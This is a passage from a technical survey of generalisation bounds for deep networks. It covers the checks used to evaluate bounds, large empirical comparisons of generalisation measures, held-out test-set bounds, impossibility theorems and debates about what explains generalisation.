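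A second result uses the training labels. Each example in a fresh batch can act as a test example for a step based on the others. To first order, that step lowers the example's loss by the step size times the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of the others. The average of this quantity over the batch is an unbiased estimate of how fast the test loss is falling. Litman and Guo use it to update a weight only when its squared average gradient exceeds the variance of its gradient across the batch divided by b − 1, where b is the batch size. With this rule, a small transformer reached 95% held-out accuracy on a modular division task after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. As with the first-pass record, the estimate is not valid on repeated passes over the data, because it needs batches that are independent of the earlier run.

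### What the owner of a large network can compute

Some of these methods need too much storage to be practical. For 60,000 images and ten outputs, the full tangent kernel has 600,000 rows and columns, takes up 1.4 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, and changes at every training step. Wei and colleagues need only one kernel, with the weights fixed, and they approximate it using a single output, which reduces the storage to 14 gigabytes. The total curvature is easier to estimate, because it needs only products of the curvature matrix with random vectors, and each product takes a few gradient computations. A strict guarantee would also have to allow for the error of that estimate.

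| Method | What it provides | Computable for a large network? |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass loss | Guarantee for the average of the successive networks | Yes, at almost no cost |
| GCV | Estimate for ridge regression on fixed features | Yes for the features, but it does not cover the fine-tuned network |
| Leave-one-out along the run | Estimate | No, except for least squares |
| Han and Imaizumi | Estimate under a specific data model | Yes, but real images and text do not fit the model |
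| Yang and Chaudhari | Estimate of the average gap | Only on small tasks so far |
| Gradient-based Γ | Indicator of the gap, without the remainder | Yes, shown for ResNet-18 |
| Curvature along the path | Guarantee for the returned network | Approximately, but no experiments yet |
| Litman and Guo's one-step rate | Estimate of how fast the test loss falls | Yes, on fresh batches |

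## Testing whether a bound explains generalisation

A valid bound may be too loose to certify anything, and a tight one may not explain why training worked. You can assess candidate bounds for a trained network with the five checks below, ordered from least to most work.

1. Is the bound below chance? For ten equally common classes, it must be below 90%. If 95% of messages are harmless, always answering "harmless" has an error rate of 5%, so a bound of 20% is vacuous there.
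2. Does it cover the network as trained, or only a compressed, noisy or averaged stand-in?
3. Does it fall as fast as the test error when the training set grows? The owner can train on a quarter of the data and on all of it, and compare the two ratios.
4. Does it rise when the labels are random? This takes one more training run.
5. Does it put differently trained networks in the order of their generalisation gaps? This takes dozens of networks at least.

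If a bound holds for every data source and is below 90% on the true labels, it passes the random-label check automatically, because it can hardly ever be below 90% on random labels. The check is more useful for generalisation measures, which are quantities meant to track the generalisation gap, either taken from a bound without its constants or invented.

### What the checks find in practice

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, want more than a bound that rises when the labels are randomised. The random-label experiment changed only the data, so an explanation should identify the property of the data that accounts for the difference in generalisation. They propose coherence, the degree to which the gradients of different examples point in the same direction.

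Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate it with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. Each example has its own input feature. In the "real" data set, all examples also share a sixth feature that predicts the label. The four gradients add up on the shared feature, so its weight grows four times as fast as the others. Gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one. For a new example with label −1, the model predicts −0.8. In the "random" data set the shared feature is missing, so the model fits each example separately and predicts 0 for the new one. The model fits the training data exactly in both cases. Chatterjee and Zielinski also report that their measure of coherence takes very different values on real and random data for several common vision networks.

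Some well-regarded measures fail the check on growing data sets. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images of clothing and tracked the path norm, which adds up the products of weights along all paths from input to output. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started at 100,000 or more and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three set-ups.

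A measure can even change when the predictor does not. Some networks give the same output if all the weights of a layer are multiplied by a constant. For these networks, Zhang and Louis prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces the same predictor at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching weight decay schedule. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can differ between the two runs by orders of magnitude.

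They also tested a PAC-Bayes measure that responds much less to such changes. It gave nearly identical values for MNIST, the clothing images and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed clearly. Another PAC-Bayes bound uses the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training set. Zhang and Louis estimate this probability with a Gaussian process, an idealised model of a very wide network. This bound put the three data sets in the right order, stayed close to the test errors and rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels. But it gives the same value for every optimiser, and the Gaussian process leaves out how a network learns its own features.

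### The large comparisons of 2019 and 2020

The two best-known tests of the ranking check are dated, and their networks are small by current standards. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) used three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), which gave 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks, and the study covered more than 40 measures. Every run stopped at the same training loss, because otherwise differences in loss would have predicted the generalisation gap.

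For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the larger measure also had the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if this held for every pair, −1 if the order was reversed in every pair, and about 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms, with margins | −0.54 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 |
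| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| PAC-Bayes, equal noise on every weight | 0.29 |
| Path norm | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 |
| True gap plus random error of 5 points | 0.44 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.71 |

Sharpness depends on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before the training error passes 10%. The last two rows are for comparison. The best measure ranked the networks about as well as estimates of each generalisation gap with a typical error of five percentage points would. The measure based on spectral norms put about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order. One reason is that more dropout reduced the gap but increased the norms.

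A measure can also correlate with generalisation because of a single setting, such as depth. In this collection, a measure that tracked depth perfectly but was otherwise random would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. On this average, the depth-only measure scores 0.11, the best sharpness measure 0.52 and the spectral measure −0.43.

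An average can hide a failure, however, because a measure that is right in nine kinds of comparison and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of only 10%. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, judged 24 measures by their worst case instead. They used 1.6 million pairs of runs on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The two networks in a pair differed in one setting, and the researchers discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation gap was within the noise. For changes of width, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained.

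Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction for all random seeds. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some products of Frobenius norms grew with the data in shallow, narrow networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed.

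*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) repeated both kinds of analysis on medical images. PAC-Bayes measures that scale the noise to each weight again correlated best overall with the generalisation gap, and many measures again failed completely in at least one comparison.

### The bounds against the checks

The table applies the five checks to the main kinds of bound. The numbers in the last column are rank correlations from Jiang and colleagues.

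| Bound | Below chance? | Network as trained? | Falls with more data? | Rises with random labels? | Ranks networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, whole class | No (430%) | Yes | Yes, as 1/√n | No | No (VC dimension −0.25) |
| kl bound, whole class | No (almost 100%) | Yes | Not visibly at this size | No, if both fits are exact | Only by training error |
| Description length | Yes (16.9% for a safety judge) | No, a compressed version | Yes, if the description stays short | Yes, to 90% or more | Little tested |
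| Norms and margins | No | Yes | No, grew as n^0.68 in one test | In some runs | Mixed (−0.54 to 0.37) |
| Exact fits in linear regression | Yes (0.83 against 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little tested |
| Uniform stability | Only for tiny step sizes or tiny networks | Yes | Not at a fixed step size | No | Little tested |
| Share of random weights that fit | Yes | No, a random draw | Yes | Yes | Not between optimisers |
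| First-pass losses | Yes | No, the average over the pass | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one pass |
| 10,000 held-out examples | Yes (2.4%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The result in the regression row holds only for normally distributed inputs. Only the last row passes every check without such an assumption, and its method uses no theory of learning.

### The held-out test set

Suppose the owner keeps 10,000 labelled images out of training and the trained network gets 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 2.0%. The kl inequality for one fixed predictor, with ln 20 / 10,000 on the right-hand side, then limits the test error to about 2.4% with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation gives 2.25%.

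No training-data bound reported for a deep network trained from scratch in the ordinary way comes this close. The best bounds so far are 1.8% on MNIST, for a test error of 0.5%, and 17.4% on CIFAR-10, for a test error of 5.8%. At the same 99% confidence, 10,000 held-out images would give bounds of about 0.7% and 6.5%.

The held-out bound can be tighter because it has no term for the complexity of the network. When the held-out and training error rates are equal, it is tighter than a description-length bound if m/n exceeds ln(1/δ)/(C + ln(1/δ)), where m is the number of held-out examples, n the number of training examples and C the description length in nats. For a description of 6,000 nats and 60,000 training images, 30 held-out images are enough. If the network classifies all 30 correctly, the held-out bound is 9.5%, the same as the description-length bound for a network with no errors on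 the 60,000 training images. To get a bound of 2.4% from the training set alone, a network with a training error of 1% would need a description of about 440 bits, the size of 14 weights.

The test-set bound uses only the number of mistakes and the number of examples, so the same calculation would apply to a lookup table or a human expert. It doesn't predict how another network would perform, such as one with twice the width or one trained on half the data. Dziugaite and colleagues call the bound, viewed as a theory, "essentially silent". Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call it a measurement after the fact. They contrast it with the VC bound, which predicts how learning algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions. That prediction is wrong for large networks, but it can be tested by experiment.

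Holding out data leaves less for training. If the test error falls as n^−0.43, training on 50,000 images instead of 60,000 raises it from about 1.85% to 2.0%. Retraining on all the images afterwards is possible, but the certificate covers only the network that was tested. Reusing the test set to choose between networks also weakens the certificate. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks by their held-out error adds ln 1,000 to the numerator and raises the bound from 2.4% to 2.7%.

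A training-data bound is worth using when examples are so scarce that the network needs all of them for training, and a very short description is available. For the prompt with a 17.4-nat description and 160 training examples, the bound is about as tight at 95% confidence as one from 24 held-out examples. Someone who can't spare that many does better with the training-data bound. Neither bound is tight with so few examples, since three mistakes on 24 held-out examples give a bound of 34%.

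### Why no bound can be tight for everything

None of the measures Jiang and colleagues tested came close to giving a tight bound. This may be partly because the proofs are loose, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what better proofs can achieve. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the test error for every learning algorithm and every data source. They call a setting overparameterised if the training set is too small for any algorithm to succeed on all the data sources considered.

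Suppose a class shatters a set of 120,000 images, the source draws uniformly from this set, and each image has a fixed label chosen by a coin toss. The owner has 60,000 draws and a predictor h that fits them all. This could have happened in two ways.

- The algorithm always returns h when h fits, and h happens to be the true labelling. The test error is 0%.
- The algorithm picks an exact fit at random. About 61% of the images never came up in training, and h is wrong on half of those. The test error is about 30%.

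The predictor and the training set are the same in both histories, so any number calculated from them is off by at least 15 points in one of the two. A valid bound has to hold in the bad history, so it is 30 points too high in the good one. The general theorem applies to any class of large VC dimension d and any training set of at most d/2 examples. For any estimate, there is a case like one of these two in which it is off by at least about 12.5 points about half of the time or more.

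Gastpar and colleagues say the theorem covers VC, Rademacher, norm-based and flatness-based bounds, but acknowledge that others may classify these bounds differently. The theorem does not rule out a tight bound for a particular network on a particular task.

A bound may also use full knowledge of the algorithm, as stability bounds do. The bound's tightness then trades off against the algorithm's accuracy. In one example, each input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the correct label is a weighted sum of them modulo 11. This gives 11 classes, and any two different rules of this kind agree on only one input in eleven. Suppose the training set has n examples, fewer than d, and the algorithm prefers rules that use only the first n numbers. For about 90% of training sets, exactly one such rule fits, whatever the labels are.

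If the true rule is of the preferred kind, the algorithm has found it, and the test error is 0%. Otherwise the fit is a coincidence, and the test error is 91%. Even someone who knows the algorithm completely can't tell from the training set which case holds. Gastpar and colleagues prove that any estimate of the test error for such an algorithm is off by 45 points or more with a probability above 40%, which is little better than choosing between 0% and 91% at random. If an algorithm ignored its data, its training error would be an unbiased estimate of its test error, but it would learn nothing.

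Networks can represent the simpler, modulo 2 version of these rules, and some special architectures provably learn a suitable part of them by gradient descent. These cases are quite different from a network trained on photographs. This result applies to any method of calculating a bound, whereas the earlier result of Nagarajan and Kolter applied only to uniform bounds and particular sources.

According to Gastpar and colleagues, a theorem can avoid this limit in two ways. It can specify the data sources for which it is meant to be tight, or it can assume that the algorithm cannot learn the troublesome rules. They recommend that every new bound for overparameterised models do one or the other. A held-out test set also avoids the limit, because it uses examples that the rest of the bound does not. Description-length bounds are not uniformly tight. They can be tight for networks with short descriptions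 but are loose for all others, including those that work well.

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) fix a family of sources and ask for an estimate that is close on average over the family. Their first negative result is that every class of large VC dimension d contains a subset of predictors with the following property. If an algorithm always returns a member of the subset when one fits the training data, any estimate is off by at least 25 points with a probability of at least one in six. The theorem applies only when there are at most √d/10 training examples, so for 60,000 examples d must be at least 360 billion, far more than the running example's network has. What happens between √d and d examples is an open question.

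An algorithm has a tight bound if it is sufficiently stable when several examples are removed from the training set. Gastpar and colleagues also relate tightness to the conditional variance of the loss. If the same training set could have come from several sources, and the trained predictor's test error differs widely between them, no estimate computed from the training set can be close to the test error for every source. A tight estimate exists if the test error is nearly the same for all of them, but the theorem does not give a practical way to compute it.

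### What counts as an explanation

Dziugaite and colleagues place a good theory of generalisation between the VC bound, which depends on almost nothing about the case at hand, and the test-set bound, which depends on every detail of it. Their example is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that picks the boundary with the largest margin. With 600 features and 60,000 examples, the VC dimension alone explains why it generalises. If it generalises equally well as the number of features grows without limit, the VC dimension cannot be the reason, but the margin can be. A bound that uses the norm of the trained weights may then match the test error, but multiplying the weights by ten after training changes the bound and not the error. The norm results from the data and the algorithm, and it explains the error only as long as nobody changes it directly.

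Description-length bounds are strong candidates for explaining generalisation, because they can guarantee an error rate below chance and they distinguish true labels from random ones. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such results already explain the behaviour of deep networks. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Wilson thinks three ingredients are enough: a flexible class of predictors, a loss that penalises poor fit, and a preference for simple predictors, meaning those with short programs, among those that fit.

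Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that a different code can make the same short predictor long, whereas the capacity of a class doesn't depend on the code. For example, a list of 1,000 networks fixed before training has a uniform bound of 0.9% on the gap for 60,000 examples, even if each network takes millions of bits to write down. In their view, norm-based bounds don't link a single predictor's simplicity to its generalisation, because they use the trained network's norm only to pick out a class. Compression bounds do apply to single predictors, but they are small only if the prior suits the task. Their developers justify the prior by the structure in real data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues think this assumption needs its own argument.

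The guarantee does not need that assumption, since it holds for any code fixed in advance. But it does not explain why a short description exists for handwritten digits in a code that people chose for convenience. Zhang and Louis also worry that a bound optimised for tightness may lose the qualitative insight it was meant to give. A network compressed to a few thousand bits may also work for different reasons than the original.

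Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap. The world itself may be simple, but they find that claim too sweeping to explain much. The way people collect and sort data may produce simple patterns. Or the assumption may hold only in particular domains, as with the statistical regularities of natural images, in which case an explanation would cover one domain at a time. They cite some evidence for this last option from Teney and colleagues, who argue that the simplicity preference of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for image classification but unsuitable for tabular data.

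### No free lunch

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, examines the prior further. It starts from a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows by counting that no learner can do better than chance on average over all tasks. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that agree with this, and for each possible value, exactly 19^15 of them send 0 to that value. Averaged over all of these functions, every guess about 0 is equally good.

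Shown that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves, people guess that 0 maps to 0, because f(x) = x fits. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19, also fits, and it maps 0 to 9. The first function belongs to a class of 361 straight lines, and the second to a class of 361 cubics that share their two leading terms. If we had fixed either class before seeing the data, the finite-class bound would be the same for both functions, so the bound can't be the reason for preferring the line.

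Generalisation bounds are consistent with this theorem because they hold for every task but are small for only a few. In any given code, models with descriptions of 6,000 nats or less can exactly fit fewer than one in 10^57,000 of the possible labellings of the 60,000 images.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argue that a prior's past success does not justify using it again, because learning which prior to use is itself a learning problem and the same counting applies to it. However many tasks have been solved, the record is equally compatible with every possible function as the next task. Evolution does not help either. If a population of creatures starts with all possible functions in equal numbers, and only those that answer correctly survive each day, the survivors do no better than chance on the next new input.

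Their own proposal is a prior that favours predictors accessible to the learner. A predictor gets more weight if a short program can produce it using the information the learner already has, including stored data and existing code. They prove that a learner with this prior falls behind another predictor only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data to be predicted. This learner cannot be computed exactly, so it is an ideal rather than a usable method. The theorem also only compares predictors, so it does not guarantee that the ideal learner will do well on a task where no accessible predictor does.
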